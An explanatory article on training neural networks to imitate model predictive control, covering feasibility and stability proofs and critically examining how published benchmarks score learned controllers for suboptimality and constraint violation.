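# Neural networks that imitate model predictive control: measuring suboptimality and constraint violation, and whether feasibility guarantees survive learning

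## What is model predictive control, and why train a network to imitate it?

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a physical system by repeatedly planning its actions. At every time step, a computer starts from the system's current state, uses a mathematical model to find the best sequence of actions for the next few seconds or minutes, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new state. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1980s, and engineers now also use it to control walking robots, quadrotors and miniature racing cars. Its main advantage is that it accounts for limits in advance. For example, a plan covering the next ten steps slows the pump before the tank is full.

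This planning takes computing time, and on fast systems or cheap hardware there may not be enough. One remedy is to solve the planning problem beforehand for many situations, train a neural network on the solutions, and let the network run the system. The network is far quicker, but the usual proof that MPC keeps a system within its limits assumes that the plans meet every constraint, so it does not automatically cover a network that only approximates those plans.

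### The optimisation problem

A good first example is the simulated pair of water tanks in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026). A pump fills the first tank, which drains through a hole into the second. The second tank drains out through another hole. The aim is to hold the water at about 17.4 cm in the first tank and 15 cm in the second.

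The state $x$ is the information about the present that the model uses to predict the future, here the two water levels. The input $u$ is what the controller can set, here the pump voltage. The dynamics are the rule $x^+ = f(x,u)$ that gives the next state. Over each 1.4-second interval, the first tank gains water in proportion to the voltage and loses it in proportion to the square root of its level. The constraints, written $x \in \mathcal X$ and $u \in \mathcal U$, limit the levels to between 0.1 and 30 cm and the voltage to between 0 and 24 V.

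A plan is a sequence of $N$ inputs, $\mathbf u = (u_0, \dots, u_{N-1})$, where $N$ is the horizon. Wang and colleagues use ten steps, so each plan covers 14 seconds. To compare plans one needs a cost. The stage cost $\ell(x,u)$ charges for each step spent away from the target; for the tanks it is the squared error in the levels plus 0.2 times the squared difference between the voltage and 7.28 V, the voltage that holds the levels steady. A terminal cost $V_f$ stands in for everything that happens after the horizon runs out, and the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$ is a region in which the plan must end. The MPC problem at state $x$ is then

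$$V_N(x) = \min_{\mathbf u} J_N(x,\mathbf u), \qquad J_N(x,\mathbf u) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + V_f(x_N),$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x, \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \in \mathcal X, \quad u_i \in \mathcal U \quad (i = 0,\dots,N-1), \quad x_N \in \mathcal X_f .$$

The solver is the numerical program that performs the minimisation. It returns the optimal plan $\mathbf u^*(x)$. The optimal cost $V_N(x)$, as a function of the starting state, is the value function. A state is feasible if at least one plan from it meets every constraint, and the feasible set $\mathcal X_N$ is the set of all such states. It can be much smaller than $\mathcal X$. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of water levels at random within the limits, and the solver found a plan for 6,372 of them. The terminal set is an ellipse that extends only about a centimetre from the target levels, and 14 seconds is presumably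 too short to reach it from many starting levels.

Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, breaks the running controller into four steps: estimate the state, solve the problem from that estimate, apply the first input for one sampling interval, then measure again and repeat with the horizon moved one step along. The other nine voltages in the tank plan are predictions, and the pump never has to follow them. If somebody scoops a jug of water out of the second tank, the next measurement picks up the drop and the next plan starts from the new level. So although each plan is a fixed sequence, the controller as a whole is a feedback law, a function from states to inputs:

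$$\kappa_N(x) = u_0^*(x).$$

This function is what a neural controller has to imitate.

### Why a feasible start stays feasible

A controller that plans ahead can still reach a state from which it cannot avoid violating a constraint. Lee's example is a cart rolling towards a wall at 1 m/s that can brake at up to 2 m/s², so it needs $v^2/2a = 0.25$ m to stop. If it has only 0.15 m left before the required clearance, no input can prevent it from violating that clearance, even though it has not yet broken any limit. A controller with a short horizon and no condition on where its plans end can drive the cart into such a state even if each plan satisfied the constraints over its horizon.

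The terminal set is there to rule this out. The designer picks it together with a simple terminal controller $\kappa_f$, often a linear feedback, such that for every $x$ in $\mathcal X_f \subseteq \mathcal X$:

- $\kappa_f(x) \in \mathcal U$ and $f(x,\kappa_f(x)) \in \mathcal X_f$, so the terminal controller can keep the system in the terminal set for ever without breaking a limit;
- $V_f(f(x,\kappa_f(x))) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,\kappa_f(x))$, so the terminal cost drops at each such step by at least the stage cost.

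The upper condition, invariance, gives recursive feasibility, meaning that a controller started in a feasible state always moves to another feasible state. The proof is short, and nearly all later results in the subject rely on it.

1. At a feasible state $x$ the solver returns $\mathbf u^* = (u_0^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*)$, with predicted states $x_0^* = x, x_1^*, \dots, x_N^*$. All of them meet the constraints, and $x_N^*$ lies in $\mathcal X_f$.
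2. The controller applies $u_0^*$. If the model is exact, the system arrives at $x_1^*$.
3. From $x_1^*$, the leftover inputs $u_1^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*$ retrace the rest of the old prediction, which already met the constraints. This leftover plan is one input short, and it stops at $x_N^*$.
4. Append the terminal controller's input $\kappa_f(x_N^*)$. By the invariance condition it respects the input limits and the system lands in $\mathcal X_f$ again.

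The shifted plan $\tilde{\mathbf u} = (u_1^*, \dots, u_{N-1}^*, \kappa_f(x_N^*))$ therefore has the right length and meets every constraint, so $x_1^*$ is feasible. The same argument applies at every later step. The proof requires only that the shifted plan exists; the solver does not have to use it, though it is a sensible starting guess for the next solve. The textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2022) warns that disturbances, model error or errors in the estimated state may destroy this guarantee of feasibility.

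A system with a single number as its state shows the same thing in arithmetic one can do by hand. Let

$$x^+ = 2x + u, \qquad |u| \le 1, \qquad |x| \le 1.5, \qquad \mathcal X_f = \{x : |x| \le 1\}.$$

Without input, the state doubles at every step, so the controller must keep counteracting this growth. The feasible set is $|x| \le 1$ for any horizon $N \ge 1$ and any cost function.

Every state with $|x| \le 1$ is feasible. The input $u = -x$ is within its limit and gives $x^+ = 2x - x = x$, so a plan that repeats it $N$ times keeps the state at $x$ and therefore ends in the terminal set.

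Now suppose $x > 1$. The hardest possible push back is $u = -1$, so $x^+ \ge 2x - 1$, which is the same as

$$x^+ - 1 \ge 2(x - 1).$$

The excess over 1 at least doubles at each step whatever the input, so no plan of any length returns to the terminal set. By symmetry, the same holds for $x < -1$. The state 1.2, like the cart with 0.15 m left, is still within its limit, here 1.5, but even full braking takes it to 1.4 and then to 1.8.

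(The feasible set and the terminal set coincide here because the terminal set is already the largest one in which any controller could hold the state. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, covers this case in a remark, and adds that a smaller terminal set also shrinks the set of feasible starting states.)

### Why the system settles

Staying within limits for ever is not yet reaching the target. For that the proof looks at what the shifted plan costs. Compared with the old plan, it saves the stage cost of the step just taken, pays for one extra step at the end, and swaps the old terminal cost for a new one:

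$$J_N(x_1^*,\tilde{\mathbf u}) = V_N(x) - \ell(x,u_0^*) + \big[\ell(x_N^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*)) + V_f(f(x_N^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*))) - V_f(x_N^*)\big].$$

By the condition on the terminal cost, the bracket is zero or negative. The solver's new plan costs no more than the shifted one, so

$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) - \ell(x,\kappa_N(x)).$$

The value function falls at every step by at least the stage cost just paid. It cannot fall below zero, so the stage costs over the whole infinite run add up to no more than $V_N$ at the start. They must then shrink to nothing, and since the stage cost grows with distance from the target, the state must approach the target. Rawlings and colleagues compare this to a mechanical system that loses its stored energy to friction and comes to rest. (Their full theorem also needs an upper bound on $V_N$ near the target, to make sure that a system starting close by does not first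 wander far off.)

The scalar example satisfies the feasibility condition but not this one. At $x = 1$, the only input that keeps the next state feasible is $u = -1$, which leaves the state at 1 forever, so no terminal cost can decrease there. The example is therefore suitable only for calculations about feasibility.

How much of the proof depends on the plan being optimal? The feasibility half doesn't use it at all. Any plan that meets every constraint can take the place of $\mathbf u^*$ in the four steps, and Wang and colleagues build their analysis of approximate controllers on exactly this. Write $\hat{\mathbf u}(x)$ for the plan of a neural controller. If it is feasible, the stability half becomes

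$$V_N(x^+) \le V_N(x) + \big[J_N(x,\hat{\mathbf u}(x)) - V_N(x)\big] - \ell(x,\hat u_0(x)),$$

where the bracket is the plan's suboptimality, the amount by which it costs more than the solver's. As long as that is smaller than the stage cost, the value function still falls. A somewhat wasteful plan does little harm.

The proof, however, requires the network's plans to meet every constraint exactly. If the predicted trajectory ends even slightly outside $\mathcal X_f$, the design does not guarantee that the terminal controller can take over from there, and step 4 fails. If an intermediate state violates a constraint, the leftover plan in step 3 inherits the violation. Training a network to match the solver's answers closely does not establish that its plans meet every constraint.

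### The cost of solving online, and explicit MPC

With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and linear inequality constraints, the MPC problem is a convex quadratic program, for which good methods exist. With nonlinear dynamics, such as the square roots in the tank model, it is generally nonconvex. A solver then repeatedly simplifies the problem around its current guess and solves the simplified version to update that guess. The number of iterations depends on the state, and the solver must finish before the next input is due, with time left to estimate the state and send the command. Lee points out that the average solving time is the wrong measure, because one overrun is enough for the system to receive an input computed for a state it has already left.

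In the linear case, explicit MPC avoids online optimization by solving the problem for all states beforehand. Once we know which inequalities hold with equality at the optimum, we can find the optimal plan by solving linear equations, and the plan is an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). The feasible set therefore divides into regions, each with its own formula, and the controller only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula online. Rawlings and colleagues do this by hand for the system $x^+ = x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, a horizon of two and a simple quadratic cost. They obtain $u = -\tfrac{3}{5}x$ for $|x| \le \tfrac{5}{3}$, and the maximum input towards the origin beyond that.

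The problem is the number of regions. Each input in a plan can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or in between, so a two-step plan allows nine patterns, of which five occur in the textbook example. A ten-step plan with one input allows $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. Adding upper and lower limits on two state variables at each of the ten steps raises the number of conceivable patterns above 200 trillion. Most never occur, but in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inequalities, as Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) note in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, and the offline computation and the memory for the table increase with it. For nonlinear problems, even obtaining an accurate explicit solution is hard.

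### What the network learns

A neural network avoids the table. The designer chooses how large the network is, and evaluating it takes the same number of operations at every state. The idea goes back to Parisini and Zoppoli's *A Receding-Horizon Regulator for Nonlinear Systems and a Neural Approximation* (1995), which treats nonlinear systems with constraints on both state and input. *Nonlinear Stabilization by Receding-Horizon Neural Regulators*, a companion conference paper by Parisini, Sanguineti and Zoppoli from the same year, also computes the feedback law offline rather than running a solver alongside the system.

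Current timings show what there is to gain. Alsmeier and colleagues compared the solver IPOPT with a network on one thread of a laptop processor, for a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state:

| System and method | Mean time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, solver (IPOPT) | 20.73 | 85.79 |
| Reactor, network | 0.59 | 1.85 |
| Tanks, solver (SLSQP) | 140.26 | not reported |
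| Tanks, network | 0.0426 | not reported |
| Tanks, network with repair step | 1.33 | not reported |

In Wang and colleagues' tank example, the network alone is about 3,300 times faster than the solver, but its plans may break constraints, and adding a repair step reduces the speedup to 105 times. Neither the reactor nor the tanks need this speed. The reactor's controller acts every half minute and the tanks' every 1.4 seconds, so both solvers finish well before the next action is due. The speedup would matter for systems that move much faster, or for control hardware much less powerful than a laptop.

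Networks that imitate MPC differ in what they output. The reactor network of Alsmeier and colleagues takes four concentrations and returns one number, the feed concentration to apply now. Wang and colleagues' tank network takes two levels and returns all ten voltages of the plan. The system receives only the first input, but the shifted-plan argument uses the other nine. With the whole plan, one can run it through the model and check every constraint, including the terminal set, before applying any voltage to the pump. If the network returns only the first input, one can still check that input and the next state against their limits. Checking that the next state is feasible is harder because it depends on $\mathcal X_N$, which is easy to write down for the scalar example and usually very hard for larger systems. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*,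 treat the first input as a special case of the sequence and learn the sequence because it better supports their stability analysis. Alsmeier and colleagues do without the rest of the plan, but they have to give the solver stricter limits than the real ones from the start.

Then there is the question of what to train on. Most of this work is imitation: draw many states, run the solver on each, throw away the infeasible ones, and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ to make

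$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\|\hat{\mathbf u}_\theta(x^{(j)}) - \mathbf u^*(x^{(j)})\big\|^2$$

small. Wang and colleagues did this with their 6,372 feasible states and a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. Other data sets are far larger: Yu and colleagues used 6 million solved problems and Alsmeier and colleagues about 6.4 million. At the mean solving time in the table, 6.4 million reactor problems come to some 37 hours on one processor thread, all of it before the controller goes into service.

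The alternative is to leave the solver out and train on the control objective itself, making

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big[J_N\big(x^{(j)},\hat{\mathbf u}_\theta(x^{(j)})\big) + \text{penalty for broken constraints}\Big]$$

small. One draws a starting state, runs the network's inputs through the model, computes how the resulting cost would change with each weight, takes a small step downhill and draws another state. Åkesson and Toivonen (2006) describe early versions of this by Parisini and Zoppoli and by Seong and Widrow, both with a stochastic-approximation algorithm, meaning one that improves the weights from random samples in just this fashion.

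Both training methods have weaknesses that matter for constraints. The squared error in imitation penalizes an error of 0.01 equally in every direction, although near a limit only an error in one direction causes a violation. It also handles discontinuities poorly. Rawlings and colleagues give a two-state nonlinear system whose MPC law is discontinuous. At such a jump, a least-squares fit tends towards the average of two quite different plans, which may be infeasible in a nonconvex problem. Training on the objective avoids both problems and needs no solved examples. But a penalty only discourages violations, so training can produce a network that violates constraints slightly to achieve a lower cost, and without the solver's answers we can't tell how far that cost is from the optimum. Yu and colleagues combine elements of both methods. They keep the solver's plans as the training target,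 but their loss also penalizes how far the network's inputs move the predicted states from the solver's.

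## How is a network scored against a solver on random feasible initial states?

Most comparisons between a neural controller and a solver follow the same recipe:

1. Draw starting states at random.
2. Run the solver on each of them.
3. Discard the states for which the solver finds no plan.
4. Run the network on the rest.
5. Compare the costs of the two plans from each state, and check the network's plan against the constraints.

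This is an open-loop test, which scores one plan from one starting state without executing it. In a closed-loop test, the controller runs the system step by step, so its errors affect later states. Both tests draw starting states at random and use a solver as the reference, and their scores depend on choices that result tables often omit.

### Drawing the states

An average over test states depends on how those states are sampled. In a supplementary example, Alsmeier and colleagues drew 100 starting states uniformly from an estimate of the feasible set. In their tank test, Wang and colleagues drew states uniformly and then filtered them with the solver, which is nearly equivalent.

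Uniform draws reach the edges of the feasible set, where constraints matter most, but in higher dimensions they almost never land near the target, where a working controller spends most of its time. For example, if states are drawn uniformly from a box centred on the target, the chance that every state variable falls within a tenth of the distance from the centre to the edge is one in a hundred with two variables and one in a million with six.

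Another option is to sample states around normal operation. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (2023), which studies networks that allocate power generation, scales a reference demand by a common factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and adds about 5% noise to each load. This is sensible if demand stays near the reference, but it leaves states near the edges of the feasible set almost untested.

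In the scalar example, $x^+ = 2x + u$ with terminal set $|x| \le 1$, the same network can have a failure rate of 1% or practically zero, depending on the sampling distribution. Suppose the horizon is one step, the solver's answer is $u = -x$, and the network's input is off by 0.01 in the direction away from the target. The next state is then 0.01 further out than the current one, so the plan misses the terminal set only from states with $|x| > 0.99$. Such states make up 1% of uniform draws from the feasible set, but less than one in a million draws from a normal distribution centered on the target with standard deviation 0.2.

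Training and test distributions can also differ without anyone pointing it out. In *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Pillitteri and Bemporad (2026) trained a controller for a simulated three-link robot arm on states with joint velocities of up to 5 rad/s in either direction, but their test scenarios all start with the arm at rest. The arm moves during each four-second run, so the tests include some moving states, but only those the controller reaches from rest. A push may put the arm in a state far from any that they tested.

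### Discarding the states without a plan

If a solver returns no plan, there may be none, or the solver may have failed to find one. Solvers can often prove that a convex problem has no plan. For a nonconvex problem, programs such as IPOPT and SLSQP search from an initial guess and can run out of iterations or get stuck at a point where no small change reduces the constraint violation.

In the tank example, 3,628 draws dropped out at this step. Most of those states are probably infeasible, but a failed SLSQP run doesn't prove that any particular one is. Counting solver failures as infeasible states probably makes the test easier, because the states where a solver fails tend to be difficult, and a network trained on the solver's output has no examples there.

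Pillitteri and Bemporad go further and require the solver to complete a whole closed-loop run. They replace every scenario in which IPOPT fails to converge until they have 100, so IPOPT succeeds in all 100 by construction, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They do not report how many scenarios they replaced. Their own controller, in which a network sets up a small optimisation problem for the first input only, also completes all 100. A fast solver scheme that takes a single optimisation step per control step completes 88, and a plain network completes 73. The figures for these three controllers are comparable with one another because all three faced the same scenarios, but the selection excludes any scenario that a network could complete and IPOPT could not.

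An improvement that takes little extra work is to rerun the solver on the failed states from several other initial guesses, then report how many states were solved, how many were proved infeasible and how many remain undecided.

### The solver's plan as a reference

Even when the solver succeeds, its plan may only be locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves it but a very different plan would have a lower objective value. The plan it finds can depend on its initial guess, and *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (2025) writes the solver's answer as a function of both the state and that guess. If the guesses are random, a single state has a distribution of reference plans.

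A vehicle with an obstacle between it and its target can pass on the left or the right, and a local solver usually stays on the side where its initial guess put it. If the better side costs 10 and the solver ends up on the other at a cost of 12, a network plan that costs 11.9 looks slightly better than optimal, although its cost is 19% higher than that of the best plan. Scoring by the distance between the network's inputs and the solver's can have the opposite effect and make a good plan look bad. If the network passes on the right and the solver passes on the left at the same cost, the approximation error is large even though the network's plan is no worse.

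*Toward Near-Globally Optimal Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Diffusion Models* (2024) describes generating training data by solving the control problem at each state from many random initial guesses. A tester can do the same for each test state and use the feasible solution with the lowest objective value as the reference. This multiplies the solving time, but that is rarely a serious problem for 100 test states.

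Another check needs no extra solves. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, imitated a controller that swings up a pendulum in the shortest possible time. For each solved state, they compare the time to reach the target with a weighted average over nearby states from other runs. If the solver's plan takes much longer from one state than from its neighbours, the solver probably found a poor local optimum there. They give such examples less weight in training, but the comparison could also flag doubtful references in a test. It can't settle cases where two different plans are equally fast.

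A results table should include the solver's own violations, because solvers also work to a tolerance. In the tank example, the largest violation is about $1.8 \times 10^{-9}$ for the solver's plans, 2.45 for the raw network's and $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the network's plans after repair. The solver's violations are negligible there, but not in the robot-arm runs. The arm's joint-velocity limit of 5 rad/s is soft, meaning that a controller may exceed it but incurs a penalty. The arm exceeds this limit by up to 2.65 rad/s under IPOPT and by at most 1.42 rad/s under Pillitteri and Bemporad's controller. Without the IPOPT figure, a reader would attribute the 1.42 rad/s to learning error.

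Which plans count as feasible also depends on the tolerance. Wang and colleagues found that 38.56% of the raw network's plans met the constraints, and that 99.92% did after at most ten rounds of repair, which leaves five failures among 6,372 states. If the largest violation after repair refers to the same states, as it seems to, those five plans violate the constraints by less than 0.00001 and would all pass with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, which is common in work on learned optimisation. How much this matters depends on the constraint. A thousandth of a centimetre of water is negligible in practice, but a designer who wants to use the recursive-feasibility proof has to tighten the limits slightly to compensate for the tolerance.

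The 6,372 test states are also the training states. This probably distorts the results little, because the network has 2,610 adjustable weights and cannot simply have memorised the 63,720 voltages in the data. Its plans break a constraint from 61% of these states, and it would hardly do better on new ones.

Training data can also leak into the test set in less obvious ways. States from the same run are very similar, and De Baecke and colleagues point out that MPC data are strongly correlated both within and across runs. If a tester shuffles all the rows and holds out a tenth of them, the test set will contain near copies of training states. Holding out whole runs avoids most of this overlap, and drawing fresh states avoids all of it.

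### Suboptimality and constraint residual

Write $F$ for the cost of the network's plan and $F^*$ for the cost of the solver's plan from the same state. The usual score for cost is the relative suboptimality

$$S = \frac{\max(0,\, F - F^*)}{F^*}.$$

A value of 0.05 means that the network's plan costs 5% more than the solver's. If the network's plan is cheaper, $S$ is zero.

For the constraints, write each one as a lower and an upper bound on some function $c$ of the plan, $b^l \le c \le b^u$. The constraint residual is

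$$r = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - b^u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b^l - c), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0,a).$$

If a pump voltage must stay between 0 and 24 V, a planned 25 V gives $r = 1$, a planned $-1$ V gives $r = -1$, and anything within the limits gives 0. For an equality constraint, the two bounds coincide and $r$ is the difference between the two sides. Because $r$ has a sign, errors in opposite directions cancel unless absolute values are taken before averaging.

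If a network outputs the planned states along with the inputs, the dynamics $x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i)$ become equality constraints that its output can violate. The tank network outputs only voltages, so its plans satisfy the dynamics automatically.

### The HardNet++ test

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, used these two scores on a planning problem for a unicycle, here a simple vehicle that drives in the direction it faces and can turn on the spot. Its state consists of a position $(x,y)$ and a heading $\theta$. Its inputs are a speed $v$ between 0 and 2 and a turn rate $\omega$ between $-1.5$ and 1.5. Over one time step $\Delta t$,

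$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, v_k\cos\theta_k, \quad y_{k+1} = y_k + \Delta t\, v_k\sin\theta_k, \quad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \Delta t\,\omega_k .$$

The vehicle should reach the point $(3.5, 0)$ with heading zero, and it must stay outside an ellipse centered at the origin, about 2.8 units long and 2.1 wide, so $0.51x^2 + 0.91y^2 \ge 1$. The cost is the sum of the squared distances from the target state and 0.1 times the squared inputs, with position errors at the last step weighted ten times as heavily. With a horizon of ten steps, a plan has 30 state values and 20 inputs. It must satisfy 30 equalities (the dynamics) and 50 inequalities (40 input limits and ten obstacle conditions).

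The problem has no terminal set and the vehicle can stop instantly, so standing still is a feasible plan from any position outside the ellipse. Requiring "random feasible initial conditions" therefore excludes very few draws here, whereas it excluded more than a third of them in the tank example. The test also contains no states like $x = 1$ in the scalar example, from which only one input keeps the system feasible.

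Goertzen and colleagues compared three networks, all of which learn without solved examples:

- HardNet++ has two hidden layers of 200 neurons and a final layer that corrects the plan towards the constraints, here in 500 small steps.
- DC3, an earlier method, computes part of the plan from the equalities and then reduces the violated inequalities by gradient steps. Goertzen and colleagues tried both its published settings and their own, and report the most favourable results.
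- The soft-constrained network has only a penalty for violations during training.

IPOPT computed the reference plans. The paper gives neither the distribution of the 100 initial conditions nor the number of initial guesses per state, and the solver may well have taken the longer way around the obstacle in some cases.

| | HardNet++ average | HardNet++ maximum | DC3 average | DC3 maximum | Soft penalty average | Soft penalty maximum |
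|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality $S$ | 0.0137 | 0.181 | 0.136 | 1.22 | 0.248 | 1.23 |
| Dynamics residual | 0.00134 | 0.0578 | 0 | 0 | 0.00851 | 0.209 |
| Input residual | 0.0000906 | 0.00989 | 0.0000263 | 0.0211 | 0.000274 | 0.109 |
| Obstacle residual | 0.0000447 | 0.00574 | 0.000213 | 0.0663 | 0.000185 | 0.0446 |

HardNet++ produces plans with clearly lower cost than DC3's. Its plans exceed the solver's cost by 1.4% on average and 18% in the worst case. DC3's average excess is ten times as large, and its worst plan has more than twice the solver's cost.

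The constraint results are more mixed. HardNet++ has the smallest worst-case violations of the input limits and the obstacle condition. DC3 follows the dynamics exactly and has the lowest average input residual. DC3's average and maximum violations of the obstacle condition are larger than the soft-constrained network's, although Goertzen and colleagues write that the soft-constrained network performs worst on worst-case violations.

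The obstacle residual measures a shortfall in $0.51x^2 + 0.91y^2$, so it has to be converted to a distance. A residual of 0.0663 corresponds to a planned position 0.035 to 0.047 units inside the ellipse, depending on where the vehicle enters. For HardNet++, the deepest planned incursion is 0.003 to 0.004 units. A modest safety margin around the obstacle would cover either incursion if the vehicle followed its planned path.

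### When the planned states do not follow the dynamics

With a nonzero dynamics residual, it does not. The vehicle receives only the inputs, and these take it somewhere other than where the plan puts it. The largest dynamics residual for HardNet++ is 0.0578. If that is an error in heading early in the plan, then after three more units of driving the vehicle is about 0.17 units to the side of its planned path. That is some forty times the deepest planned incursion into the obstacle. (It may be an error in position instead, which would do less harm. The published figure does not separate the two.)

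The cost is also affected, as a one-step example shows. Consider the system $x^+ = x + u$ with initial state 1 and cost $x_1^2 + u_0^2$. The solver returns $u_0 = -0.5$, which gives $x_1 = 0.5$ and a cost of 0.5. Suppose a network instead outputs $u_0 = -0.45$ together with the planned state $x_1 = 0.5$. That input actually leads to 0.55, so the dynamics residual has size 0.05.

- On paper, the plan costs $0.5^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.4525$. This is less than the optimum, so $S = 0$.
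- In simulation, the same input costs $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$, which is 1% more than the optimum.
- If there were also a limit $x_1 \le 0.5$, the planned state would meet it and the real one would exceed it by 0.05.

The remedy is to discard the planned states, run the inputs through the model from the true starting state, and recompute the cost and the residuals. This would change nothing for DC3. HardNet++ has a small average dynamics residual and a large lead on cost, so its lead would probably survive, but the published table does not establish this. Goertzen and colleagues also show closed-loop paths from one sample starting state. HardNet++ stays close to the solver's path and DC3 takes a longer route, which supports the ranking on cost for that starting state.

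### Averages, counts and units

Averaging the residual over all constraints and tests can hide a serious violation. Suppose a network's plan must satisfy 200 constraints, and in 100 tests the network violates one constraint once, by 0.5. The average residual is $0.5 / 20{,}000 = 0.000025$, which a reader who sees only that figure would mistake for rounding error.

The mean and maximum residuals together give a lower bound on the number of violations, which must be at least the sum of all residuals divided by the largest one. The HardNet++ test has ten obstacle conditions in each of 100 plans, so the residuals add up to $1{,}000 \times 0.0000447 = 0.0447$, and dividing by 0.00574 gives at least eight violations. All eight could belong to a single plan, or all 100 plans could cut the corner by a tiny amount. The share of plans that enter the obstacle could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

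Reporting a percentage solves this only if it is the percentage of plans that violate a constraint, not the percentage of constraints violated. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee et al., 2026) reports the share of constraints violated, along with the mean and maximum violation. On a small optimisation problem with five variables, a network trained with a penalty violated 100% of the equality constraints, with a mean violation of 0.0159. In another experiment, with a unicycle among obstacles, a penalty-trained network violated only 2.6% of the constraints, but the vehicle drove into an obstacle on the path shown in the paper. This can happen because each time step adds a new set of constraints, most of which don't involve the nearest obstacle.

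Units are another problem. The dynamics residuals in the HardNet++ test mix lengths with angles, and the input residuals mix speeds with turn rates. In the tank example, the raw network's largest violation is 2.45, and how serious that is depends on which constraint is violated. If it is a voltage limit, the violation is a tenth of the pump's range. If it is a water level limit, the violation is 2.45 cm. If it is the terminal constraint, which Wang and colleagues define by $V_f(x) \le 3.63$, the plan ends at most about 0.4 cm outside the terminal set.

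Pillitteri and Bemporad avoid this by listing the violations separately. Their plain network exceeds the torque limits by up to 46.3 N m and the acceleration limit by up to 20.8 rad/s². The torque limits are 50 N m for two joints and 20 N m for the third, and the acceleration limit is 20 rad/s², so at worst the network's torques and accelerations reach about twice their limits or more. Dividing each violation by its limit would put them on one scale, although a designer may still care far more about one constraint than another.

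### Clipping and dividing

$S$ contains two further traps, one in the numerator and one in the denominator.

In *Πnet*, Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) set negative gaps to zero because a method that breaks constraints may reach a lower cost than the optimum and should get no credit for that. This is reasonable, but a plan whose negative gap is set to zero then scores as well as a perfect one. In the unicycle experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the penalty-trained network has an average cost of about 438,000, compared with about 862,000 for the network that respects every constraint. Measured against that network, the penalty-trained one would have $S = 0$.

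*The Voice of Optimization* (2018) assigns a suboptimality of zero to every infeasible answer. Its maximum suboptimality therefore covers only the feasible answers, and readers need to consider it alongside the maximum infeasibility in the neighbouring column. A network that gave infeasible answers to every hard problem and good answers to the easy ones would have a low maximum suboptimality.

A negative gap can also occur without a violation, because the solver may have found a poor local optimum. In a closed-loop test, it can also occur because the solver plans over a shorter period than the test run. Pillitteri and Bemporad use the cost under IPOPT as a lower bound, but IPOPT plans only 0.75 seconds ahead and the run lasts four seconds. The best plan for the next 0.75 seconds need not be best for the whole run, so another controller could achieve a lower cost without violating any constraints.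 Clipping negative gaps to zero makes all of these cases look like a perfect match.

$S$ divides by the optimal cost $F^*$, which goes to zero at the target in a problem like that of Goertzen and colleagues, so $S$ becomes meaningless there. An extra cost of 0.01 is 0.01% of an optimal cost of 100 but 100% of an optimal cost of 0.01. The worst case of 1.22 for DC3 may come from a long detour, or from a start so close to the target that the optimal cost was tiny. The absolute gap in cost would distinguish between these explanations.

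The robot-arm results show how much the choice of average matters. Pillitteri and Bemporad report that their controller's cost is 4.7% higher than IPOPT's, which is the mean of the 100 individual ratios. Dividing the mean costs instead, 3,642.5 by 3,574.9, gives 1.9%. For the plain network the two figures are 12.0% and 8.5%, and for the fast solver scheme 17.5% and 19.5%. High-cost scenarios dominate the ratio of the means, while low-cost ones can strongly influence the mean of the ratios. The three controllers rank the same either way, but the estimated cost increase for Pillitteri and Bemporad's controller differs by more than a factor of two.

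The formula gives the wrong sign when the solver's cost is negative. This can happen with costs that represent money or contain a sine, as in the small optimisation problem of Zhao and colleagues, but not with squared errors. In that problem, IPOPT reached an average objective of $-0.3494$ and the penalty-trained network a worse $-0.1755$. These averages give $S \approx -0.50$, as if the network had beaten the solver by 50%. Dividing by $|F^*|$ instead corrects the sign.

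### The Πnet test

Grontas and colleagues also report a small MPC test in which most of these difficulties cannot arise. A point in the plane moves by up to 1 in each coordinate per step and must stay in the square $[-10,10]^2$. The target, $(3,-12)$, lies outside the square, so the optimal plan moves the point to the edge and keeps it there. The cost sums the squared distances from the target and the squared inputs. They trained a network on this cost, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and a final layer that projects the plan onto the constraints, and tested it from 1,000 starting points drawn uniformly from the square. The average suboptimality was about 0.02%, and every plan met the constraints to within $10^{-3}$.

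The solver is a reliable reference for this problem. Standing still is feasible from every initial state, so none have to be discarded. The problem is convex, so the solver's optimum is global. The target is out of reach, so the stage cost is always at least 4 and the denominator stays well above zero.

The cost of the starting position and the constraint tolerance both affect the 0.02% figure. The sum includes the starting position's cost, which no controller can change. With a horizon of two, for instance, the optimal plan from $(-10, 10)$ has a cost of 1,240 and standing still has a cost of 1,306, so a network that had learned nothing would score only 5% worse than the solver. The difference grows quickly with longer horizons. The tolerance matters because, for a point at rest at the edge, moving 0.001 over the line lowers the cost of that step by about 0.1%, five times the reported average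 gap. For starts near that edge, the test cannot distinguish a gap of 0.02% from a slight violation.

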